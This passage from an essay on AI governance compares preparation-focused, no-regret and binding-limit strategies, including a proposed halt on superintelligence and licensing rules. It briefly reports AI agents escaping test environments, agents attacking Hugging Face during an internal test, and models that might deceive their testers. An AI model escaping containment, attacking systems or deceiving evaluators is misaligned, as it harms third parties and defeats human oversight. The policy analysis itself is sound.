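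Wasted effort is a tolerable risk, but making a bad government more capable is a much more serious one. To address this, weeatquince favoured checks and incentives over measures that just give leaders more ability to do as they wish. An independent regulator clearly fits this preference. Expert staff are a less clear case, since they could help a government restrain dangerous AI or use it.

### Radical optionality

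Almost seven years later, Winter and Bullock of LawAI made a similar argument on a far larger scale. Under what they call radical optionality, governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and put enormous effort into being able to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society should handle them.
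3. A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

If all of these are true, a government that waits for certainty will end up overseeing a technology without understanding it or having hired the staff it needs.

People who trust markets will object mainly to the claim that oversight is inevitable. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with them and share much of the usual criticism of nuclear power regulation, but point out that nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably useful in war, governments will intervene, so anyone who expects them not to must be assuming, at least tacitly, that AI will not become that powerful. Ball is a partial exception, since he takes superintelligence seriously and still opposes most early rules. Events have supported Winter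 and Bullock's prediction, however. They warned in April 2026 that an unprepared government might regulate incompetently, and the export controls on Mythos and Fable followed in June.

Winter and Bullock also reject the strict precautionary principle, which bars developers from proceeding until they have proved their technology safe. Every important technology carries some risk, so the strict principle would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future, and it ignores the harm a ban can do. They object less to the EU's milder version, which weighs the harms of regulating against the harms of failing to regulate. They give more attention to the argument that human extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. They reply that authoritarian states would probably continue the research if democracies stopped, and that the benefits of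 AI might be just as "infinite", since it could prevent some other catastrophe.

With no reliable way to compare the two, Winter and Bullock rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. This rule is weaker than it looks, because people can consult the record only if no technology has yet destroyed them, so the record is little evidence of whether one will. The record also partly reflects successful regulation, such as the Montreal Protocol, which they mention and which limited the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

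Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend produce information or expertise. The Biden administration, for example, proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and their precautions against theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to email the Commerce Department once every few months. The Trump administration abandoned the rule. Winter and Bullock would also protect employees who tell the government about a serious danger when their company has broken no law. That might matter for a model like Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, because a company that released such a model without warning would probably have done nothing illegal. They also argue that governments should test models themselves and recruit more experts than they need today, perhaps with a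 reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. Bullock (2026), a shorter restatement for the newsletter AI Frontiers, compares government salaries with the billion-dollar offers Meta has made to a few top researchers, and concludes that governments cannot match such pay but could at least hire faster.

Most of this would hardly affect the companies. LawAI concedes in its announcement of the essay that some other safety measures slow innovation, but Winter and Bullock recommend only those that they think would hardly slow it. The strategy is therefore easy to support, but it excludes any measure that would work only by slowing somebody down.

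### Money with a 95% chance of being wasted

The "radical" part of the proposal is that governments would set hardly any limit on the money, effort and political capital they put into these measures. Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify its cost "a thousand times over in expectation."

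Some invented figures show what the claim requires. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on AI expertise, with a 5% chance that the money does any good. If it does, it raises the chance that the arrival of transformative AI goes well by 0.01 percentage points. A good outcome is worth $200 trillion more than a bad one, which is less than two years of the world's economic output. The expected benefit is then 0.05 × 0.0001 × $200 trillion = $1 billion, and the programme breaks even. To justify the cost a thousand times over, it would have to raise the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points, or the outcome would have to be worth far more. "A thousand times over" is therefore an exaggeration for most programmes, but the stakes are high enough to justify spending even if much of it is wasted.

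The argument holds up much less well if the programme might do harm. The calculation assumed that the money does nothing in the other 95% of cases. If there is instead a 6% chance that the programme makes a good outcome less likely, by the same one in ten thousand, the expected benefit of $1 billion becomes an expected loss of $200 million, on top of the $1 billion the government has spent. Larger stakes would increase the loss. This is Muehlhauser's problem of grants that succeed and do damage, on a larger scale. Winter and Bullock do say that governments should be wary of counterproductive measures. But their argument about spending applies only once somebody has established that a measure will probably help, which is the part that people find difficult.

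Money is also the easiest of the three resources to replace. A rich country can find another billion dollars, but it cannot quickly find another hundred people who understand frontier models. A legislature that spends months on a useless bill also has less time and goodwill for a useful one. The same reasoning would also justify almost unlimited spending on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, so a government that applied it consistently would still have to choose among them.

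This argument also bears an awkward resemblance to the one about infinite losses that Winter and Bullock reject. Both multiply a small probability by an enormous stake, and the result outweighs ordinary costs. Winter and Bullock can reply that 5% is not a tiny probability and that they are asking only for taxpayers' money, whereas strict precaution would forbid the technology altogether. That is a good reply for a testing agency with a budget of a few hundred million dollars, but it is less convincing as a general justification for spending.

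### Powers that governments might abuse

Winter and Bullock raise the objection that governments with new powers may look for reasons to use them. They reply that the powers they recommend, such as collecting reports and running tests, are hard to abuse badly, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. In his later article, Bullock cannot promise that nobody will misuse new authority, but he expects companies to be better off with a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action.

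The events of June 2026 support both sides of the argument. The US government had hardly any powers designed for AI, yet it found a very powerful tool in its export rules, so keeping regulators weak did not stop them from acting. But officials with better information might have used the same rules sooner or more often. Supervision by elected politicians also offers little protection when the politicians themselves want to use that tool. A reader of Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June that, in the reader's account, ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the technology industry. The reader argued that it is very difficult to build an expert staff and test ideas if a president can dismiss the people in charge at will.

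Flexibility can also weaken democratic control. An agency that skips public consultation can change its rules faster, but the public loses a chance to object. Winter and Bullock accept that governments have to balance flexibility against democratic control. But they think poor preparation is the greater threat to democracy, because a government taken by surprise may feel forced to seize control of AI development and run it in secret, as Aschenbrenner predicts.

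The objection that worries them most is that a government might use its capacity to entrench itself or punish its enemies. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. In a real emergency, though, one might want the government to be able to force a company to change a dangerous model. Given this tension, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their recommendations. They also suggest allowing officials to use only "law-following" AI, which reliably refuses illegal orders.

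This is a sensible restriction, but it means that radical optionality deliberately gives up some options. If a developer's model turned out to be dangerous next month, a government that had followed the advice would know more about the danger and have better people to assess it. But it might still lack a law for stopping the release, and would then have to persuade the company or stretch an older power, much as American officials did with Mythos and Fable. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have flexible legal authority as well as information, and they like if-then commitments, but their worry about abuse applies more strongly to rules that give agencies more power.

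### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want governments to prepare, but they do not expect a sudden transformation. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, describes AI as normal but not minor, and compares it to electricity. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons.

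In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when developers build it. That would give governments many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects, even if AI began to improve its own design. They also think that people can control AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right aims, and that controlling it does not seem particularly hard. Events in the summer of 2026 weakened this part of their case. The agents that broke out of their test environments did so during development, before they were sold to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security would have contained the agents, but several leading developers evidently did not have it.

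Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments cannot simply compromise between the two views of AI, because a policy that protects against one future may do harm in the other. If AI might become an uncontrollable superintelligence, it makes sense to restrict it to a few organizations and monitor them closely. If AI is a normal technology, the main dangers come from people and companies using it for their own ends, and concentrating control of it makes those dangers worse.

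Narayanan and Kapoor reject a common way to handle such a conflict, which is to estimate how likely each future is and choose the policy with the highest expected value. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past journeys, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules and the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody knows the effects of the policies either, and sometimes it isn't even clear whether they are good or bad. People also disagree about values, such as whether extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive because it also prevents all future lives.

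They also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They think many scholars who opposed California's SB 1047 did so because its supporters had not justified it to people who did not already share their fears. But a government that does nothing also imposes a risk on people without their agreement. Someone who dies in a pandemic that a terrorist designed with AI has lost more freedom than a developer who had to apply for a licence. The principle is a good reason to ask for evidence before restricting anyone, but it does not specify how much evidence to demand.

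Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that people with many different values can accept, and that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They use these criteria in place of expected value. They also treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. Governments can fund research on how criminals and hostile states use AI, about which little is known. The AI Incident Database records only the failures that journalists choose to report. Officials can tell researchers what evidence would help them, and fund joint projects between researchers who disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor would also judge every other AI policy partly by what people will learn from it.

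### Resilience and no-regret policies

Narayanan and Kapoor's general strategy is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit harm. A shock might be a sudden improvement in hacking tools or the theft of a powerful model, and it need not lead to disaster if hospitals and banks have already fixed their software. The approach appeals to people who distrust forecasts because legislators don't have to predict the particular shock. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups and describe all but the last as "no regret" because they expect those measures to help whatever happens with AI.

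| What the measures do | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build the ability to respond | Research on risks, transparency from developers, technical staff in government, international cooperation | Still useful |
| Detect and limit harm from AI | Early-warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and researchers | Still useful |
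| Spread AI and its oversight widely | Competition, open models, several regulators instead of one | Might make AI harder to control |

A strictly no-regret policy would leave people at least as well off as doing nothing in every possible future, so a government could adopt it without estimating how likely each future is. Hardly any real policy meets this standard. If AI progress stalls next year, the government will have paid its AI experts for nothing, and it could have spent any subsidies for journalists or developers on something else. In practice, "no regret" means that the worst result is a small loss.

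Probabilities then matter again, but rough estimates are enough. Imagine a testing agency that costs $100 million a year and would prevent $10 billion of damage if a certain danger arose that year. It is worth paying for if the chance of the danger is above 1%, since $100 million is 1% of $10 billion. An official who puts the chance at 3% and one who puts it at 50% should both vote for the agency, even though their estimates differ more than tenfold. This is probably the best argument for no-regret measures, and people can accept it without sharing Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such estimates are worthless.

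Calling a policy no-regret does require the danger of harm to be small, which is easier to claim about a broad type of policy than about a detailed proposal. Brundage warned that international cooperation on AI could leak secrets to a hostile state, and weeatquince noted that technical experts could help a government build weapons. Transparency rules could force companies to publish something that helps a terrorist, so Winter and Bullock would send the most sensitive information to a government office instead of the public. These are mostly design problems that careful drafting can reduce, but people who call a policy no-regret have usually imagined a well-drafted version of it.

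The fourth group breaks Narayanan and Kapoor's own rule. They say that policymakers should prefer measures that do no harm if their assumptions are wrong, and they admit that open models might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend that governments "cautiously" promote open models while staying ready to change course. Governments can change course on competition or the number of regulators, but they can't recall an open model once it is published, because anyone may have a copy. The recommendation makes sense only if Narayanan and Kapoor think uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely, so they are relying on a probability, even if they prefer not to put a number on it.

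### Theft and open models

The two programmes overlap heavily and conflict on few measures. Winter and Bullock multiply probabilities by stakes and Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to, but both pairs recommend expert staff, better information, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Their methods lead to different advice mainly on measures that would help in one future and do harm in another.

The two essays differ in emphasis over the theft of AI models. A trained model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that developers set during training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Winter and Bullock make protecting the weights a priority, because a government cannot decide how people may use a system that a foreign power already has. They want the US government to write detailed security standards that are voluntary at first, and perhaps to require them of companies that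 want federal contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor treat theft as one of the shocks that society should expect. They warn that a country that relies on keeping AI in a few hands will be in trouble when a model leaks, and would rather strengthen defenses in the places where an attacker would use it. A government could do both, and neither essay rules that out.

It is harder to find a compromise on open models. Keeping options open is a strong reason to delay their release, because a government can allow a closed model to be released next year but can't recall one that has been published. Winter and Bullock do not call for a ban, but their argument about stolen weights applies just as well to weights that a company gives away. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, including bans on open models, export controls and licences to build powerful AI. They think such limits are impractical, because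 the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think the limits are dangerous, because if thousands of products depend on one company's model, a single flaw affects all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the staff of a few companies could then examine the best models closely enough to do safety research. Dependence on two or three large companies may also be as hard to reverse as the release of a model.

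For particular dangers, they advise defending the target. Information about biological weapons is already online, so they would restrict access to dangerous materials and laboratory equipment, which stops a terrorist whether or not he has used AI. In cybersecurity, they expect automated searches for flaws to help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's handling of Mythos combines nonproliferation with resilience. It restricted a model that could find thousands of flaws, but defenders who are among the first users can repair their software before attackers catch up. This works only while the restriction lasts, which depends on how soon someone else builds or steals an equally capable model.

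### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

*AI as Normal Technology* appeared in April 2025. The same month, another group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The two essays became the standard examples of opposite views. At a workshop that July, members of both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) described the two groups' shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

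They still disagreed about nearly everything further in the future. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that could do virtually everything the best humans do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. But they all wanted governments to build technical expertise, and developers to publish their safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers. They agreed that companies should not let present systems control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also wanted governments to watch for any rapid, secret improvement in AI, though only the *AI 2027* authors think this is likely to follow once AI automates its own research.

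This is good evidence that support for these measures need not depend on a person's forecast, because few people in the debate have forecasts further apart than these two groups. The statement does not mention open models, export controls or licences, the subjects on which the two forecasts lead to opposite policies. The two groups also disagreed about what would keep powerful systems safe. The *AI 2027* group thought that outside controls would fail as AI became superhuman, so developers would have to solve alignment, the problem of training AI to act on the values its makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor expected controls other than alignment to provide much of the protection.

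The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of bargain an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle on a particular decision and leave their deeper reasons unresolved. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that its supporters, who came from violently opposed ideologies, could agree on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why. Such agreements are useful when people need to act soon and have no prospect of settling the underlying dispute. Both conditions seem to hold for AI. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that common ground on policy matters more to them than common beliefs, and that if the two camps cannot achieve even the easy measures together, there is little hope for drastic ones.

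The agreement has to be about something specific. In a RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose that people on all sides need two things: a world in which humans living alongside AI keep meaningful control of their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. Hardly anyone would object to either, so a minister could not tell from them who would support a particular bill. A proposed duty to report certain incidents within a set number of days is a much better test of agreement.

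Even when people agree on a definite policy, they can later disagree about how to use it if their unstated reasons for supporting it differ. Suppose everyone supports a government testing unit, and it finds that a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. One supporter wanted the unit so that the government could stop such a model, and another wanted it so that hospitals and laboratories would have time to prepare. They agreed on the tests but may now disagree completely about how to respond to the result. A second reader of Bullock's article made the same point about keeping options open in general. The reader praised Bullock for separating the capacity to act from the decision to act, but added that the decision is the harder problem.

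Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough. They expect governments to need real restrictions if transformative AI is close and serious dangers are appearing, but they do not say what evidence would show that this point had been reached. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought in June 2026 that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable. He wrote that his company and many other safety advocates had concentrated on policies that keep options open, such as transparency laws and collecting data on jobs, because nothing more had seemed possible. "These are not enough," he concluded. He counted export controls on chips among these policies, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such controls as a form of nonproliferation and want governments to reject them.

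## The case for binding limits now

A government that follows Winter and Bullock's advice may learn that a model is dangerous and still have no legal power to stop it. Supporters of binding limits want legislators to create that power before anyone has proved the danger. They agree that nobody knows how developers will build transformative AI or what it will do, but they think governments should restrain developers because the developers don't know either.

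### From ignorance to restraint

Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures, but supporters of binding limits argue that people who lose control of a sufficiently powerful AI system may not get a second attempt. Developers also cannot show in advance that such a system is safe, because they train models instead of writing them line by line. They learn how a model behaves mainly by testing it, and a model able to deceive its testers might pass. A government can later lift a ban on a harmless system, but it cannot take back an uncontrollable one that it has permitted. Supporters conclude that developers should bear the burden of proof, as companies do when they want to sell a new drug.

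Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ten-year halt would forgo 10 units of benefit and that losing control of AI would do 1,000 units of harm. The halt is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing control by more than one percentage point, since 10 is 1% of 1,000. The decision depends on how much the halt lowers that chance, however high it was to begin with. A person who puts the danger at 20% should reject a halt that lowers it only to 19.5%, perhaps because a foreign laboratory would soon build the same system. A person who puts it at 3% should accept a halt that removes most of it. The case for a halt is therefore subject to two deep uncertainties, because people disagree about how dangerous AI is and about how much a halt would help.

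This reasoning is a form of the precautionary principle, which has several versions. Sunstein objects that the strict version would forbid the ban too, since nobody can prove a ban safe either. Winter and Bullock also reject the strict version. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a much weaker one, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone rejects that version, but legislators cannot use it to work out which measures are cost-effective.

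The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more useful version in 2006. He argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case if three conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, the other options could end in disaster, and people care little about what they might gain beyond the safe option. He added that the disaster must be a realistic possibility. We clearly have no reliable probabilities for transformative AI, and many experts think disaster is possible. The third condition is much harder to meet. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and people with those diseases care a great deal about that gain.

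### A halt to superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, want a worldwide halt. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that nobody can predict when superintelligence will arrive or which methods will produce it, but their case rests mainly on the outcome, which they think is easy to predict if developers use anything like present techniques. They expect training to give the system aims that nobody chose, and they think it would be able to pursue them against human opposition. Readers who find this convincing don't need a precautionary principle to support a halt, though someone who gives the argument a one in ten chance of being right might still support one as a precaution.

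The book suggests that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, to be led by the US and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated amount used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that governments and armies should get no exemptions, and that states should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike.

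The bill Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026 would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, according to its official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also pause all "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The United States would also have to seek a ban elsewhere through agreements and export controls.

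The definition of superintelligence is the weakest part of the bill. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Read broadly, that might cover models already on sale, and most people would not call a system superintelligent for matching a person. Sanders and Casar may intend something narrower, but a law with 20-year sentences has to be clear about what it covers.

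### Permission before training or release

A licensing system would let developers continue if they satisfied an official or an approved tester. Muehlhauser's 2023 list included a licence that companies would need before they began training a frontier model. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, proposed a later check modelled on aircraft certification. Outside experts would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that might accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results were bad enough. Amodei wanted to confine this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

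He had opposed such rules earlier because, he wrote, Anthropic expected serious risks in 2023 and 2024 but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. Its own voluntary safety policy showed how hard it was to set requirements in advance. When a company does this, he thought, the requirements that hardly matter will very likely take up 95% of the work, while some of the largest risks are left out. He changed his mind in 2026 because models like Mythos had made the dangers specific enough to test for.

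During an internal test a month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. By the end of November, Amodei was also proposing compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Any licensing system also needs a standard of proof. If developers cannot yet show that a powerful system is safe, an agency that demands proof will issue no licences, which in effect imposes a halt. An agency that accepts less will approve some systems that may be dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, think regulators would accept too little, and companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." *Coordinated Pausing*, an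 earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a compromise in which developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities and resume once they meet set safety thresholds. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The compromise puts less of the burden of proof on developers, because they may continue until a test finds a dangerous ability, but it works only if the tests can detect such abilities.

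### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that companies may be close to automating AI research and that AI could then advance too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They asked only for these tools, not for a slowdown, although Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that they had urged the government to slow AI down.

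The difference explains how so many people could sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. A government could grant the signatories' request in full without ever slowing anyone down, so the request is closer to Winter and Bullock's programme than to MIRI's treaty.

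Amodei, who had signed the statement, went further in September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he added that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.
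2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so they would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step is a definite request for a binding rule, and that rule is about inspection. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation that would also limit speed directly. Common Dreams reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, and Reuters pointed out the difference, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI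 development "both infeasible and undesirable."

He also thinks a slowdown would have been pointless when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. How much researchers could learn in the extra time is a good test for any proposed delay. A pause that comes too early wastes that time, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the most dangerous systems will behave differently from anything researchers have studied, what researchers learn from the models of 2026 may not apply to those systems either.

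### What each proposal assumes about methods

None of these proposals works equally well however developers build transformative AI.

| Proposal | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Halt enforced through chips (MIRI) | Dangerous systems need many specialised chips | Someone finds a much cheaper method |
| Ban defined by ability (Sanders and Casar) | Officials can recognise a forbidden system before it is finished | An ability appears unexpectedly during training |
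| Tests before release (Amodei, June) | Large training runs produce the dangerous models | A small model is dangerous, or a large one does harm during testing |
| Wait before a model helps build its successor (Amodei, November) | Progress comes in separate models | A company improves one model continuously |

MIRI's proposed halt depends most heavily on the assumption that advanced AI requires computing facilities that inspectors can find. This is reasonable at present, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. But researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched within the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in about four and a half years.

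MIRI's researchers anticipate this, so their treaty would also restrict research into more efficient methods. In a 2023 article, Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on computing power that falls over time. A halt would probably slow efficiency research anyway, because people need large computers to test new algorithms. But the less computation a dangerous system needs, the more of ordinary life inspectors have to watch. Monitoring small clusters and academic papers is far more intrusive than monitoring a few hundred data centres, which resembles nuclear inspection. If someone could build superintelligence with little computation by adapting a model that is already public, perhaps no halt would work for long.

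Some limits would still be useful even if they rested on a mistaken guess about methods. A halt that fails after five years still provides five years for research, which is more than Amodei hopes for. The risk is that the halted research could move into secret projects, which would then be in the lead when the halt fails.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to binding limits is that other countries will carry on. If only the United States stopped, Chinese developers could catch up and then take the lead, and the danger would be just as great. This is a strong argument against a lasting American halt, but a weaker one against a treaty or a short delay. Fortune (2026) notes that some experts want something like nuclear arms control, with limits on both sides and a way to verify them. As for a short delay, the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,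 thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei would protect that lead by keeping advanced chips from China. But export controls make a treaty harder to negotiate. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance.

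If AI would have saved lives, delaying it also means that more people die. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of a halt usually reply that it would only postpone the benefits, and that work on specialised medical systems could continue in the meantime. Humanity as a whole would still get the benefits later, but people who die waiting would not, so the claim that governments can reverse an error of restraint is partly false. Sick people might still prefer to wait if the alternative were a substantial chance that everyone dies, but probably not if waiting reduced the risk by only half a percentage point.

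Limits may also concentrate power, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Licences suit large companies, which can afford the paperwork and have the most influence over the rules. Amodei runs one of the largest, Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public when he published his November proposals. He opposes letting companies escape lawsuits by complying with the new rules, and wants states to be free to go further than Congress. But Bullock told Common Dreams' readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He said the only federal bill it had supported was an industry draft that would displace some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. A general halt favours no company over another, but it gives inspectors and governments a great deal of power over computing.

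Narayanan and Kapoor object that the state should not restrict people on the basis of a belief many reasonably reject. This objection is strongest against MIRI, whose case for a halt depends on a contested theory of how AI will behave. It is weaker against embedded evaluators, since anyone who read about the summer's escaped agents has a reason to want somebody checking. The public may also support limits more than the objection suggests. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. But people who agree with that statement may not accept the inspections and prison terms needed to enforce it.

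### Could any of this pass?

Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that a treaty against frontier AI development had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the US or Europe. They advised people who want such a treaty to support the measures the two proposed in the meantime. As of early December, they are still right about a halt. The Los Angeles Times reported that Sanders and Casar's bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress. The day before the bill was unveiled, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

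The sponsors had said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, and Democrats did win. On 30 November, Casar renewed his call for a ban. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a ban would need many Republican votes unless Trump changed his mind.

Milder limits have better prospects. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to move faster on pending AI oversight bills. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now writes in his essays that the government should be able to block his company's products. But Congress has not yet passed even the milder rules, and Bullock predicts that Anthropic will fight any strong version of them. He suggested testing this by writing the bill that Amodei describes and asking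 the company whether it supports it.

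## Will waiting bring the answers in time?

Flynn and the supporters of a halt disagree partly about how much people can learn in time to use it. Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1970s, and their work helps show when a delay does more good than harm.

### Why waiting can be valuable

Suppose a government has to decide whether a company may flood a wild valley to build a dam. On present estimates, the dam would do slightly more good than harm, so a simple comparison of the two favours building it. But nobody can restore the valley afterwards, whereas if the government waits, it can still approve the dam next year, when it may know more about what the valley is worth. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that this chance to learn adds to the value of leaving such land undeveloped.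 The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

In economics, quasi-option value is what the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by putting off an irreversible commitment. It can make waiting the right choice even when a project looks worthwhile. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the idea with later work on business investment, in which a firm may put off building a profitable factory until it knows more about demand.

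Flynn's fear of path dependence is an informal version of this argument, with a law in place of the dam. The argument holds only if there is uncertainty, a commitment that is hard to reverse and a real prospect of learning something. It also assumes that only one of the two choices, acting or waiting, is hard to reverse. If delaying pollution controls may permanently damage a lake, the same reasoning favours acting early. In AI policy, both choices are hard to reverse. Legislators rarely repeal the laws that set up a regulator, but they also can't recall a published model or easily break up an industry that has grown powerful while they studied it.

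### An invented example

Imagine a policy that has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm (these numbers are invented). Once the legislature passes the policy, it cannot repeal it. Passing it today is therefore worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 units.

Now suppose that researchers could study the policy first, and that their verdict would be right 80% of the time, whether the policy is good or harmful. The legislature passes the policy only if they approve it. There is a 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% chance that the policy is good and they approve it, and a 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% chance that it is harmful and they approve it. Otherwise the legislature does nothing, which has a value of zero. The expected value is now (0.48 × 10) − (0.08 × 10) = 4 units, twice as much as before.

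But the verdict may come after the legislature has lost its chance to act. If *p* is the chance that it comes in time, waiting is worth 4*p* units, which is more than 2 only if *p* is above one half. The government can raise *p* by preparing, for example by hiring people who can run the study or giving them access to the technology. If preparing reduces the value by 0.5 units, the choices compare as follows.

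| Choice | Chance of a timely verdict | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Not needed | 2 |
| Wait without preparing | 30% | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
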